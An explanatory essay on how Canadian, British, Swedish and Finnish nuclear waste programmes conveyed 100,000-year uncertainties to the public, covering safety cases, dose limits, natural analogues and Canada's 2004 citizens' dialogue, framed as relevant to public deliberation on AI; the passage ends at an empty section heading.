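# How nuclear waste deliberations explained long-term uncertainty to the public, and what this offers public deliberation on AI

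## The waste problem and why governments turned to the public

Spent nuclear fuel is uranium fuel that operators remove from a reactor once it no longer sustains the chain reaction well enough. It remains hazardous for longer than any government has lasted. Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Finland all plan to bury it hundreds of metres down in rock, and all four have had to explain the plan to people who will not live to learn whether it worked. Over several decades, their governments and waste companies involved lay participants (members of the public who have no specialist knowledge and represent no organisation) through citizens' dialogues, lay panels, hearings and local votes, with mixed results. Public deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI) faces a related difficulty, because specialists disagree about how likely AI is to cause serious harm and how that harm would come about.

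### Spent fuel and its hazard

Fresh reactor fuel consists of ceramic uranium pellets in metal tubes, and workers can stand beside it with little protection. Inside the reactor, some uranium atoms split into lighter ones, such as caesium and strontium, while others absorb neutrons and become heavier elements, chiefly plutonium. Many of the new atoms are unstable. Each kind decays at a fixed rate, expressed as a half-life, the time in which half of any quantity decays. After a time t, the remaining share is 2^(−t/T), where T is the half-life. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so roughly a thousandth of it remains after 300 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so more than 99 per cent of it remains after 300 years, and it takes about 240,000 years to fall to a thousandth.

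The type of hazard also changes over time. Caesium decay produces gamma rays, which pass through the body, and in the first decades a person close to unshielded spent fuel could receive a fatal dose within minutes. Plutonium mainly emits alpha particles, which cannot get through skin but damage tissue from inside if someone inhales or swallows the material. Thick shielding protects people from the early danger, while the later danger depends on whether material from the fuel reaches groundwater, food or air.

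It is hard to say how long "later" lasts. Posiva, the company that built Finland's repository, estimates that the fuel will be about as radioactive as the ore it came from after around 100,000 years, according to tv3.lt's *Pavojingą kurą laidos po žeme*, a Lithuanian news report. According to a Romanian report, Antena 3's *Finlanda construiește un „mormânt” nuclear, apoi îl va închide pentru totdeauna*, Posiva estimates that the penetrating gamma radiation fades within a few hundred years but that the fuel becomes comparable to natural uranium deposits only after hundreds of thousands. The half-lives are not in dispute, but the two figures may use different measures, since the answer depends on how rich the ore is and on whether one counts radioactive decays or the harm they would do in the body.

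### Storage or disposal

Spent fuel first sits for about a year in a pool of water, which cools it and blocks the radiation. In the Nordic practice described by Dagens PS's *Klartecken*, it then goes into interim storage for around 40 years, while its heat and radioactivity fall to a level that operators can manage. After that, a country can either keep storing and looking after the fuel or choose geological disposal, which means placing the waste hundreds of metres down in rock, where it is intended to need no later care.

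*Understanding the Choices*, a 2004 discussion document from Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), compared storage with deep disposal. The NWMO had listed fourteen possible methods, including techniques to separate the long-lived elements and turn them into shorter-lived ones, and concentrated on the three that Canadian law required it to study. Storage at the reactors requires no transport, uses proven technology and keeps the fuel where people can inspect it. But somebody has to guard, fund and repair the stores for thousands of years, at sites that engineers chose for running reactors, many of them beside large bodies of water. A single central store would allow a better choice of site but would need the same unbroken care. A deep repository would remove most of the need for that care, but nobody can prove in advance that it works, because the proof would take thousands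 of years. Once the tunnels are full and closed, monitoring also becomes difficult, and removing the fuel becomes costly and hazardous.

Storage therefore relies on institutions, while disposal relies on rock, materials and calculations about how the rock and materials will behave. Nuclear Waste Services, the British developer, argues that a repository would remove the need for continuing human intervention and protect the waste from changes such as rising seas, according to *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026). About 80 per cent of the country's most hazardous waste is now at Sellafield, on the Cumbrian coast.

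The Swedish and Finnish repository design, KBS-3, puts three barriers between the fuel and the surface. The innermost is a canister with a 50 mm copper shell around a cast-iron insert; Sweden intends to deposit 6,000 of them, each with about 2 tonnes of waste, at a depth of some 470 metres, according to Nacka District Court's *Statement of the Land and Environment Court* (2018). The copper resists corrosion and the iron bears the load. The second barrier is a buffer of bentonite, a clay that swells as it takes up water, packed around each canister. The buffer limits the flow of groundwater to the canister and cushions it against movements of the rock, according to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*. It would also slow the escape of radioactive substances if the canister failed. The outer barrier is crystalline bedrock. In Finland, each canister will stand in a separate vertical hole, 8.4 metres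 deep and 1.75 metres wide, in the floor of a tunnel that workers will later fill with clay and plug. Jaakko Leino of the Finnish nuclear regulator STUK stresses in Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) that safety depends on the combination of barriers, not on any one structure or material.

### Three kinds of deep uncertainty

Insurers can price fire cover because they have records of many past house fires. No comparable record of repository failures exists, and none will exist in time to inform decisions about repositories. Parts of the problem therefore involve deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Lay participants in all four countries encountered this uncertainty in three forms.

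Physical uncertainty concerns how materials and rock behave. Some of it can be handled with cautious assumptions. When SKB, the Swedish developer, calculated the danger from earthquakes, it deliberately overestimated their frequency, and the Nacka District Court, which examined the application for the government, judged the remaining uncertainty low. This approach works when specialists agree on which assumption is cautious. Specialists disagreed, however, about how copper, the canister material, corrodes in water without oxygen, and the court found that uncertainty significant. Further experiments can narrow such a dispute, but they cannot run for 100,000 years.

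Societal uncertainty is about what people will do. Someone may drill into a forgotten repository, or a later government may stop paying for guards at a waste store. This uncertainty begins well before the distant future. Sweden expects 70 years to pass between the start of construction and final closure. Canada's repository would take in about 5.9 million bundles of fuel and operate for about 160 years, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public notice* (2026), which opened the federal review. The Swedish court could not find evidence that SKB would have the means to act hundreds or thousands of years after closure, and Östhammar, the municipality that would host the repository, did not want the ultimate responsibility. In Canada, a critic similarly complains in nuclear-news' *Summary of the Summary of the Integrated Guidelines* (2026) that NWMO would hand the site to the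 public after some 160 years and would not have to deal with corrosion in year 161. Specialists cannot test what a society will do in the year 2900, so they write scenarios, with little basis for giving them probabilities.

There is also ethical uncertainty about what the living owe to people not yet born. Finland's environment minister, Sari Multala, has called responsible handling of nuclear power, including final disposal, an obligation between generations, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). On that view, those who used the electricity should dispose of the waste. Another view is that later generations should be free to decide for themselves, perhaps with better technology, which a sealed repository makes much harder. Economists usually handle such questions with a discount rate, which shrinks future costs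 by a fixed percentage a year, but no measurement can settle which rate is right. At 3 per cent, a death a thousand years from now counts for about one seven-trillionth of a death today, while at zero it counts in full.

Choosing between storage and disposal requires judgments about materials, institutions and ethics, and technical expertise helps least with the ethics. A corrosion chemist knows far more than a lay participant about copper, perhaps somewhat more about how long archives and warning signs survive, and nothing special about duties to future generations. A person who trusts rock more than governments to keep the waste safe will lean towards disposal, while a person who thinks it wrong to close off choices may prefer storage even after accepting every figure in the developer's calculations.

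### Why the expert-led programmes stalled

For the first decades of nuclear power, governments and industry treated waste as an engineering task. Specialists chose a method, then looked for a site, and the public heard about the plans only after they were made. Critics later called this approach "decide, announce, defend", and it failed in three of the four countries.

In Canada, the federal company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited spent years on a concept for disposing of nuclear waste in the hard rock of the Canadian Shield. The federal and Ontario governments had ruled that nobody would look for a site until the concept was accepted, so an environmental assessment panel under the retired diplomat Blair Seaborn had to hold hearings on a repository with no location. In 1998 the panel concluded that the developers had, on balance, shown the concept to be safe enough for that early stage from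 a technical perspective, but not from a social one. It treated broad public support as a separate condition of acceptability, found no proof of it, and advised against adopting the concept in its existing form. It also recommended that a new agency, at arm's length from the nuclear industry, take over the work.

The British failure came a year earlier. Nirex, a company that the nuclear industry had set up to dispose of its waste, wanted to dig an underground laboratory near Sellafield to study the rock for a possible repository. The repository would have taken mainly intermediate-level waste, which is less radioactive than spent fuel. Cumbria County Council refused planning permission in 1994. Nirex appealed, and after a long public inquiry the environment secretary, John Gummer, upheld the refusal in March 1997. His reasons included scientific uncertainties and technical weaknesses in the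 proposal, and doubts about how Nirex had picked the site. The decision left the country with no plan. A House of Lords committee argued in 1999 that any new plan would need public acceptance as well as sound science.

As early as 1977, Swedish law allowed owners to fuel new reactors only if they could show an "absolutely safe" way to deal with the spent fuel, and the industry started the KBS project in response. The next step was to drill test holes around the country in search of suitable rock, but residents objected. At Kynnefjäll, in the west, they set up a watch in 1980 to keep the drillers out and kept it going for about twenty years. At Almunge, north of Stockholm, police removed protesters from a drilling site in 1985. The drilling was research and committed no one to a repository, but people nearby had little reason to think they would have a choice if the rock proved suitable.

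In Canada, Cumbria and Sweden, specialists had settled the method, and sometimes the place, before anyone asked the people affected what they would accept or what they wanted to know. Only the Canadian case comes close to being one of sound science meeting a nervous public, and even there the panel's technical approval was qualified. In Cumbria, the scientific case did badly once opponents could question it in front of an inspector. In Sweden, the dispute began before there were any results to argue over. Finland had no comparable collapse, so its experience shows how a programme kept public consent but offers little evidence of how to win it back.

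### Who proposes, who pays and who decides

Canada responded to the Seaborn panel with the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002, which required the owners of the waste, mainly the electricity companies of Ontario, Quebec and New Brunswick, to create and finance NWMO. The panel had asked for a more independent agency. NWMO studies and proposes options, and the federal government decides among them. NWMO has chosen a site in Ontario, 43 kilometres north-west of the town of Ignace and 21 kilometres south-east of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. Two federal bodies are now reviewing it jointly, as the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public Notice* (2026) on the draft guidelines explains.

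Britain separated advice from construction. In 2003 ministers set up the publicly funded Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to recommend what to do with the waste, and it has never been a developer. Today CoRWM advises the UK government and the devolved administrations, and scrutinises the state-owned Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and Nuclear Waste Services, the developer since 2022. The energy secretary chooses which areas go forward, and a community must then pass a test of public support before a repository can be built there.

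SKB belongs to the Swedish reactor owners, who pay for its work through fees into a state-controlled fund. The law requires the owners to report a research programme every three years. SKB draws up the programme for them, and the radiation safety authority, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, reviews it, most recently in *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2025* (2026). A court advises on whether the repository is permissible, the government decides, and the municipality can in practice refuse it. Surface works at the site began in January 2025, but blasting into the rock needs separate approval from the regulator, according to the municipal administration, Östhammars kommun (2026).

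Finland's two nuclear operators set up Posiva in the mid-1990s to dispose of their spent fuel, after parliament banned its export and import in 1994. Teollisuuden Voima owns 60 per cent of the company and Fortum 40 per cent, and they pay for the disposal. According to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, the government grants the licences but needs a favourable opinion from STUK, the nuclear regulator, before it can allow the repository to operate.

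In Canada, Sweden and Finland, the organisation that explains the repository's safety to the public answers to the companies that need the repository. Britain's repository developer is a public body under a government that wants more nuclear power.

| Country | Position in late 2026 | Next decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Operating licence granted in October; no start date | STUK's separate approval to begin disposal | ABC Color; Mediafax |
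| Sweden | Environmental permit final since October 2025 | Regulator's approval for rock excavation (still outstanding in mid-2026) | Östhammars kommun |
| Canada | Site chosen; federal review under way since January | Assessment of the impact statement that NWMO has to submit | Impact Assessment Agency of Canada |
| United Kingdom | No site; only areas in west Cumbria remain | Energy secretary's choice of areas for deep drilling | Cooper |

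## Putting risks over 100,000 years into words and numbers

Before a waste company could explain its repository to the public, its specialists had to decide what they were claiming about the next 100,000 years. They set out the claim in a safety case, a structured argument that the repository will be safe, with its evidence and stated uncertainties. Most of the figures in brochures and discussion documents come from safety cases, and often the wording does too.

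### From a list of processes to a dose

A safety case centres on an assessment, a chain of calculations that follows radioactive material from the waste to a person. SKB (2008) followed the usual steps in assessing the Swedish repository for short-lived waste. Its analysts listed the features, events and processes that might matter, described the repository's initial state, and stated what each barrier had to do. They wrote a reference evolution, an account of how they expected the site and the barriers to change over time, and then selected scenarios to test against it. From these they calculated how radioactive atoms would travel and what dose people would receive, and compared the result with the legal risk criterion.

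Over such periods, even the expected evolution of a repository site may have to include the onset of an ice age, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Waste Management, Volume II* (2018), a guide for licence applicants. Applicants usually treat less likely events, such as people drilling into the repository, in separate scenarios. Other calculations, often called "what if" cases, assume a failure without considering how it could happen. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) asks for a case in which an important barrier stops working during the first thousand years. The developer reports this case separately from the risk calculation because its purpose is to show what each barrier contributes.

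SKB published a worked example for "the scientifically interested layman" in Allan Hedin's *Spent nuclear fuel - how dangerous is it?* (1997). Hedin assumes that a copper canister has a centimetre-wide hole and is full of water from the start, which he calls very unrealistic. About a litre of new groundwater reaches it each year. Only about two millionths of a gram of plutonium dissolves in a litre, and plutonium needs about 3.1 million years to cross 35 centimetres of clay, by which time practically all of it has decayed. Caesium dissolves readily and crosses the clay in under 13 years, when three quarters of it still remains. The copper therefore matters most in the early centuries, while low solubility and the clay hold back the plutonium. A lay reader could not learn from a single dose figure which barrier protects against which danger.

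Every dose calculation also has to assume that someone receives the dose, and nobody knows how people will live in 50,000 years. Regulators therefore specify what to assume. Swedish developers include today's farmland, forests and lakes unless the climate in the scenario clearly rules them out, and they base drilling scenarios on present habits and technology. They cannot assume that anyone will guard the site, because the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority requires passive barriers to maintain safety after closure. They have to calculate how a borehole would affect people living nearby, but they may leave out the drill crew. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission expects applicants to estimate the dose to an intruder who does not know about the waste, even if that dose exceeds the limit.

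### Dose and risk limits in four countries

The unit of dose is the sievert, which weights radiation by the harm it does to the body. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. Some regulators limit the dose, while others limit the risk, which is the probability of receiving a dose multiplied by the probability that the dose causes harm.

| Country | Criterion for the most exposed people | What changes with time |
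|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Risk of one in a million a year (about 0.014 mSv) | Numerical test up to about 100,000 years; an illustration after that, up to a million years at most |
| Finland | Dose of 0.1 mSv a year | Applies for several thousand years; limits on releases of radioactive substances then replace it |
| United Kingdom | Risk of one in a million a year (about 0.02 mSv), as a guidance level | Applies once active control of the site ends; no fixed end date |
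| Canada | Dose of 1 mSv a year, with a design target of about 0.3 mSv | No end date; the assessment must include the period of greatest impact |

The Swedish figure in millisieverts follows from a short calculation. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority uses a factor of 7.3 per cent per sievert for the chance that a dose causes cancer, fatal or not, or hereditary damage. Dividing the permitted risk by that factor gives the yearly dose that would produce it:

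0.000001 ÷ 0.073 per sievert = 0.0000137 sieverts, or about 0.014 mSv.

The regulation gives no figure for natural background radiation, but the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has long put the world average at about 2.4 mSv a year. Roughly half of that comes from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. The Swedish limit is about 0.6 per cent of the total, or a little over 1 per cent of the total without radon. Both percentages are based on the regulator's limit, not on a forecast of what the repository will release.

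A risk limit of one in a million a year can sound trivial or alarming. If a village of 1,000 people received the maximum dose every year, about one person every thousand years would fall ill because of the repository. Over 100,000 years, that adds up to about a hundred people. A presenter who gives only one of these figures steers how the audience feels about the risk.

Canada's limit is about 73 times the dose corresponding to Sweden's risk limit, though the ratio overstates the difference. A Swedish developer multiplies each dose by its probability, so a dose of 1 mSv with a one-in-a-hundred chance would pass. A Canadian applicant can compare a scenario's dose directly with the limit. The Swedish authority also accepts a risk ten times higher when only a few people would be exposed, for example through a single drilled well.

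Sweden's risk limit stays the same throughout, but the way it is used changes over time. The authority considers that an analysis can be highly credible for about the first thousand years. Up to about 100,000 years, roughly one glacial cycle, developers still compare the calculated risk with the limit, and they support the comparison with other measures, such as the flow of radioactive substances through the barriers. Beyond that, the authority considers a strict comparison "not meaningful". If the result exceeds the limit, the developer has to explain why and describe possible improvements.

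After several thousand years, Finland's regulator limits releases of radioactive material from the rock instead of doses, because doses depend on where people live and what they eat. Canada keeps its dose limit but expects safety arguments to rely less on numbers over time. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission tells applicants to treat very long-term predictions as indicators of safety, not as guaranteed impacts. The Finnish approach is probably the easiest of these approaches to explain honestly, because it marks the point at which specialists stop claiming to know how people will live.

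Averages can also hide high risks to people living at particular times. Suppose that an earthquake has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the repository over 100,000 years, and that for a thousand years afterwards people nearby face a yearly risk of one in ten thousand. Someone living at a random time has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being in that aftermath, so their average risk is one in a hundred million a year, far below the limit. For people who do live in the aftermath, the risk is a hundred times the limit. In cases like this, the Swedish authority requires developers to report this higher figure as well as the average.

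Developers calculate the risk separately for each climate they consider possible and have to show that the repository meets the limit in every one, so a low risk in a mild climate cannot offset a high risk in a harsh one. This approach works well under deep uncertainty because nobody has to agree on how likely each climate is.

### Ancient deposits as evidence

Alongside their calculations, specialists use natural analogues, which are ancient deposits or objects whose survival is evidence about very long periods. The International Atomic Energy Agency, in a passage that the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission quotes, called them "one of the very few means" of showing the public that assessments rest on a realistic understanding of nature. They appeal to lay audiences because people can picture a lump of copper or a body of ore and see that it has lasted without having to trust a computer model.

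Canadian specialists use Cigar Lake, a rich uranium deposit in Saskatchewan, as a comparison for buried waste. The ore lies more than 400 metres down, partly wrapped in clay, and has stayed there for over a billion years with almost no radioactive trace at the surface. This is good evidence that uranium oxide, which nuclear fuel is made of, can remain in place in deep, low-oxygen groundwater. But the ore never gave off heat like spent fuel, it formed in rock that nobody had tunnelled through, and it contains few of the short-lived elements that make fresh waste so dangerous.

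The Oklo deposit in Gabon fills part of that gap. About two billion years ago, it contained enough fissile uranium to sustain chain reactions whenever groundwater flowed in. These reactions continued on and off for hundreds of thousands of years and produced plutonium and other elements also found in spent fuel. Most of the plutonium decayed close to where it formed, which supports Hedin's claim that it hardly moves. The caesium and iodine largely escaped, so a brochure that mentions only the plutonium leaves out part of the result.

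Specialists point to native copper, which occurs naturally as pure metal, as evidence of how long the canister could last. Pieces in Michigan are about a billion years old, and thin sheets have survived in mudstone on the Devon coast for well over a hundred million years. These finds show that copper can last underground for very long periods in some kinds of water, but not how fast a canister would corrode in the groundwater at the Swedish site, which specialists later disputed in court.

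Geologists found these copper and uranium deposits because they stayed in place, whereas deposits that dissolved left little to find. An analogue can therefore show that materials can survive and which conditions favoured survival, but it provides very little evidence of how often they survive.

### Parking fines, radiators and uranium ore

Hedin explains risk with a parking example. A driver who stops in a forbidden spot weighs the chance that a warden will pass against the size of the fine. The example quickly conveys that risk combines probability and consequence, but a driver knows roughly how often wardens come by and exactly what the fine is. For a repository, specialists have to calculate both the probability and the consequence, and the people harmed would not be those who took the risk.

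Another comparison concerns heat. When workers place the fuel underground, a tonne of it has a heat output of about 1,300 watts, "roughly equal to that of an ordinary radiator". This fairly answers readers who fear another Chernobyl, since the fuel can no longer drive a violent accident, but heat output doesn't indicate how poisonous the fuel is.

Hedin also writes that the canister should isolate the fuel until it is less toxic than the ore it came from. That date depends on how one measures, as the differing Finnish estimates show. The comparison can also mislead because "as toxic as natural ore" sounds harmless, but radon from uranium ore has given many miners lung cancer.

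Hedin does acknowledge in the booklet's last chapter that uncertainties can "sometimes be considerable" and grow with time, and writes that analysts therefore often assume the worst conditions within the known range. The summary, which is all that many people will read, omits this and describes the repository as meeting the requirements "with ample margin". The introduction also suggests that people "tend to be disproportionately frightened and threatened by the unknown", which a reader with a sound objection to the calculations could easily take as a dismissal.

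In a 2004 discussion document for the Canadian public, NWMO stated that advance "proof" of a deep repository "is not scientifically possible". NWMO's president, Elizabeth Dowdeswell, asked in the foreword how anyone could know the future perfectly and answered, "We can't." But people had also asked NWMO, in response to an earlier document, for a more precise description of the hazard and of the risk from transporting the fuel.

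SKB also takes visitors down into its research tunnel at Äspö, on the south-east coast, to see full-size equipment in real rock. The visit shows that the engineering exists and makes a depth of several hundred metres easier to grasp, but it does not make 100,000 years any less abstract.

Comparisons like these at least invite an argument. The calculated figures are harder for a lay reader to challenge, as Hedin's 3.1 million years for plutonium shows. He prints the formula in an appendix:

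travel time = 0.05 × L² × (ε + ρK) ÷ D.

Here L is an effective thickness of the clay, ε its porosity, ρ its density, and D the rate at which the element spreads through it. K measures how strongly the element sticks to the clay. For plutonium, Hedin uses a K of 50, which gives 3.1 million years. With a K of 3, the value he uses for americium, the answer drops to about 190,000 years. Less than half a per cent of the plutonium-239 would survive even that shorter crossing, so his conclusion holds, but the figure of 3.1 million looks far more exact than it is. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the sum, but knowing whether K should be 50 or 3 takes a laboratory and years of training.

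The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission acknowledges that even specialists cannot confirm long-term predictions, and that a model that matches an experiment perfectly may still be wrong over longer periods, when other processes may dominate. To find out whether the model itself is wrong, analysts have to build a different one and compare the two, because varying the inputs does not test the model's underlying assumptions.

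### Thirty-three people imagine Canada's future

Safety cases assume that society does not change. In 2003, NWMO instead convened 33 people to imagine how society might change and what that would mean for the waste. According to *Addressing the Long Time Horizon for Managing Used Nuclear Fuel* (Hodge, 2005), an account by a senior adviser to NWMO, the team included strong opponents and strong supporters of nuclear power, as well as engineers, lawyers, environmentalists, and Aboriginal and religious participants. Most were not strictly lay participants. They met in four workshops between June and November, guided by Global Business Network, a San Francisco consultancy. They agreed to explore rather than negotiate, and NWMO could not treat their presence as an endorsement.

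The team first listed 180 factors that might affect the outcome and grouped them into two broad uncertainties: how well society and the environment would be doing, and how big a problem the fuel would pose. They combined these into four scenarios and wrote a story for each, set 25 years ahead. In "Murphy's World", for example, the economy stagnates, terrorism increases and the amount of used fuel grows. In "Virtuous Cycles", society is strong, clean energy is cheap and the amount of fuel shrinks.

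They then looked 175 years ahead. This is seven generations, a traditional Aboriginal planning horizon, and roughly the time needed to find a site and build, fill and close a repository. The four stories branched into twelve. In "Into the Dark", society has collapsed, nobody understands the danger, and signs warning against digging encourage people to dig. In "Cycles and Paradoxes", the system fails because decades of safe management have made people complacent.

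Hodge also justifies the 175-year horizon by saying that the fuel's radioactivity falls by a factor of about a billion in that period. This cannot be right, because a billionfold fall takes thirty halvings and caesium-137 halves fewer than six times in 175 years. Even counting the atoms that decay within weeks of the fuel leaving the reactor, radioactivity falls by a factor closer to tens of thousands. The figure appeared in a conference paper by an adviser close to the work, and few lay readers would have had reason to doubt it.

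Beyond 175 years, the team could no longer write stories with a beginning, middle and end. For 500 years ahead, it produced sixteen short descriptions of possible conditions, such as ecological collapse or a new totalitarianism. For 10,000 years, it managed only a list of about seventy "what if" questions, some of them close to science fiction. Hodge openly reports this breakdown, which is perhaps the most useful result of the exercise because it shows how far ahead a varied group of informed people could see before they were only guessing. A safety case doesn't show this limit, because it assumes that a farmer keeps drinking from the same well throughout the period.

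The team still put the stories to practical use by turning them into some 65 questions to ask of any plan, such as whether it would work if institutions collapsed or money ran out. NWMO's assessment team then rescored the three options under three of the 175-year futures. In the two pessimistic futures, deep disposal did clearly better than storage, and storage at the reactors did worst. In the optimistic one, the three options scored so closely that small changes in scoring could have put any of them first. When the analysts also assumed that money for storage would last forever, storage at the reactors came slightly ahead.

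The team's own values shaped the stories, as Hodge admits, and the assessors used only three of the twelve, leaving out "Into the Dark" and the other stories of complete collapse. Even so, the test showed how much the ranking of the options depended on assumptions about future society, which no dose figure could have shown.

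## Asking citizens about values instead of technology: Canada's 2004 dialogue

Most people can say whether those who used the electricity should deal with the waste, even if few can check a dose calculation. In early 2004, NWMO put that kind of question to the public. It paid Canadian Policy Research Networks (CPRN), a not-for-profit think-tank in Ottawa, to bring together 462 people in twelve cities for a day each. Watling, Maxwell and colleagues (2004) explain in *Responsible Action*, CPRN's report on the dialogue, that the organisers wanted to learn which values people would apply to the choice of how to manage the waste once they had thought about it. They did not intend to turn participants into experts on nuclear fuel in a day, or to have them judge the technical methods.

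### Recruiting the participants

To recruit participants, a polling firm called 9,686 people at random and asked each one how they felt about nuclear energy, so that people with strong views would not dominate the sessions. Five sessions took place in Ontario, which produced 91 per cent of Canada's spent fuel. Three sessions were in French. About 40 people attended each session, which lasted nine hours on a Saturday or Sunday between January and March.

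Watling and colleagues consider it reasonable to conclude that the group generally reflected the views of Canadians. Its age profile was close to the country's, but 57 per cent of participants were men, and only about 6 per cent had not finished high school, compared with about 23 per cent of Canadians aged 25 to 64. Strong opponents of nuclear power were also under-represented, making up about 18 per cent of participants, compared with 28 per cent of respondents in a national poll for the Canadian Nuclear Association a few months earlier. Having fewer strong opponents probably made it easier to reach agreement in a dialogue about trust in the nuclear industry.

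### From "do we know enough?" to "who should decide?"

The organisers adapted ChoiceWork, a method developed by the firm Viewpoint Learning from research by its chair, Daniel Yankelovich, into how public opinion develops. In Yankelovich's account, people go through a stage of "working through" between learning the facts and reaching a judgment. They face conflicts among their own values and consider what they would give up. Public information campaigns are usually based on the assumption that the facts are enough. Before people have worked through an unfamiliar subject, their opinions on it are unstable and can mislead anyone who relies on them. ChoiceWork facilitators try to fit this stage into a single day.

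Participants used a workbook with basic facts and four scenarios. Each scenario described a view that part of society might hold, with arguments for and against. CPRN and NWMO staff developed the workbook together, drawing heavily on research papers that NWMO had commissioned. Four reviewers checked the draft for balance and accuracy. One was Blair Seaborn, whose panel had advised against the previous disposal concept in 1998. Independent specialists also looked for bias at a workshop. After the first two sessions, the organisers added material on the existing waste stores, current research and other countries' plans.

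Two scenarios differed in how much they left to later generations. Under "use the knowledge we have today", Canada would adopt a long-term plan now and leave as little as possible for later generations to do. Under "choice for future generations", it would rely on the existing stores for many years while developing the knowledge and institutions that later generations would need to make a better decision. The other two scenarios dealt with trust. One emphasised governments, as regulators and as shareholders of the power companies, while the other emphasised affected communities and civil society and gave communities a right to refuse a facility.

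Although lay participants could not settle in a day whether scientists knew enough to bury the fuel, the generational scenarios let them discuss that uncertainty by considering who should bear the consequences if scientists did not. But the dialogue did not fully separate values from facts. The argument for acting now included the claim that "we have enough scientific and technical knowledge to make decisions", while the argument for waiting included the claim that much remained unknown. Someone who felt a duty to act but doubted the science had to give a single mark to an argument that combined that duty with confidence in the science.

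### How the day worked

The day began with a briefing from two facilitators and a short NWMO video. Participants asked questions, introduced themselves and named a main concern, and rated each scenario from 1 (totally unfavourable) to 7 (totally favourable). The facilitators then explained that people in a dialogue assume others have pieces of the answer, whereas debaters look for flaws in the other side's case.

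Small groups without facilitators discussed what they most wanted to see in a long-term plan. They reported back, and all the participants looked for points on which a broad majority agreed. In the afternoon, they repeated these steps to discuss which choices they were willing to make to get that plan. Finally, they marked the four scenarios again, this time with space to add conditions, and marked the vision they had written themselves.

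| Scenario | Favourable, morning | Favourable, evening | Unfavourable, morning | Unfavourable, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the knowledge we have today | 43% | 66% | 43% | 17% |
| Choice for future generations | 68% | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Role of governments | 62% | 67% | 25% | 14% |
| Role of communities and civil society | 76% | 72% | 12% | 11% |
| Participants' own vision | – | 77% | – | 8% |

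These percentages, from Watling and colleagues, count marks of 5 to 7 as favourable and 1 to 3 as unfavourable.

Support for acting on present knowledge rose by 23 points, much more than support for any other scenario. Some of that rise may have come from the rating form. In the morning, participants rated the scenario as written, but in the evening they could make their support conditional, and 350 of the 462 did so for at least one rating. The most common condition for acting on present knowledge, in 144 of 390 comments, was that later generations must be able to reach the fuel or apply better technology. A participant who gave the scenario a 6 on that condition was rating something quite different from the scenario in the workbook.

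Many participants also stopped treating the generational scenarios as alternatives. In the morning, 43 per cent favoured one and 68 per cent the other, so at least 11 per cent favoured both. By evening, that minimum had risen to 35 per cent. Watling and colleagues see this as people combining the best of two positions, which the organisers had encouraged by never asking them to choose. But ChoiceWork is supposed to confront people with what they would give up, and here they could largely avoid it. Someone must eventually decide whether to seal a repository and give up easy access, and the ratings do not show which value participants would have sacrificed.

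Opposition to a strong role for governments fell from 25 to 14 per cent, although participants repeatedly said they did not trust government or industry. They concluded that only the federal government could make the final decision on behalf of everyone, and they added conditions to limit it. Nearly half of these conditions were about giving citizens, communities and specialists a say first. Many participants doubted any community would volunteer to take the waste, and if none did, they expected the federal government to choose.

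The 77 per cent rating for their own vision is respectable, but only five points above the evening figure for the communities scenario, which the organisers had written. Each session wrote its own vision, so the figure combines ratings of twelve different texts. Watling and colleagues afterwards combined the points shared by at least seven sessions into a list of eleven, and they present the rating as support for that list.

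### What participants concluded about not knowing

Participants in all twelve sessions agreed that the present generation should act now, that later generations should have access to the fuel, and that Canada should pay for research into better methods. Participants in all twelve also wanted more public education, wide consultation before the government decided, and an independent watchdog.

Some of this came from anger. Participants were shocked to learn that Canada had started using nuclear power some thirty years earlier without a long-term plan for the waste, and that they had known so little about it. They did not want to repeat the mistake by assuming too much. A participant in Halifax was scared that people might be "naïve enough to think that we have all of the answers". Several in Ottawa wanted to use the expected life of the existing stores as a deadline, so that research could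 not become an excuse for delaying a decision.

The watchdog would include specialists from many fields as well as citizens. One Ottawa participant wanted it to have enough money to run its own public information campaigns and to warn people if a government agency was failing. The facilitators had already described the mandates of the bodies that regulated the fuel, so participants were asking for oversight beyond what they had heard about.

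These conclusions are a sensible response to deep uncertainty, because people can start work, keep checking and avoid steps that later generations cannot undo even if they disagree about how likely a canister is to fail.

Participants were also pleased with the day. In the closing questionnaire, 89 per cent agreed it had been worthwhile, 92 per cent said they would attend another dialogue, and 85 per cent found the workbook clear and useful. Only 51 per cent said the same of the information they had received beforehand. None of the seven items covered whether the material was balanced or whether participants had their technical questions answered. The high marks are therefore good evidence that the organisers ran the sessions well, but weak evidence that participants were well informed.

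### The questions that had to wait

A participant in Ottawa asked, "How safe are these storage systems?" It was reasonable to ask this before discussing duties to future generations, and answering it would have required something like a safety case. The facilitators answered the questions they could and passed technical ones that needed more explanation to CPRN and NWMO, which replied to the group as soon as possible. After the first three sessions, the organisers changed question time because they feared that exchanges between individuals and facilitators would distract from values. Participants had no chance to question specialists who disagreed with one another, and one of the two sources of technical answers was NWMO, the developer.

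Participants did not compare disposal methods or possible sites, and had too little information to do so. Some said they would feel safest with the fuel somewhere remote, while others wanted to leave it where it was. In Thunder Bay, one person worried that deep burial would remove the incentive to keep looking for something better. Most recognised that choosing a location would need a fuller comparison of costs and benefits.

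The lack of technical discussion also affected the values participants expressed. Many wanted later generations to have access to the fuel because they expected science to make the waste harmless or turn it into a resource. A participant in Montreal reasoned that people who had worked out how to build a nuclear bomb could surely find a way to destroy the waste. That is a technical forecast, and anyone who thinks it unlikely has less reason to keep the fuel accessible. The dialogue recorded the preference for access without testing the forecast it partly rested on.

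### Specialists at the kitchen table

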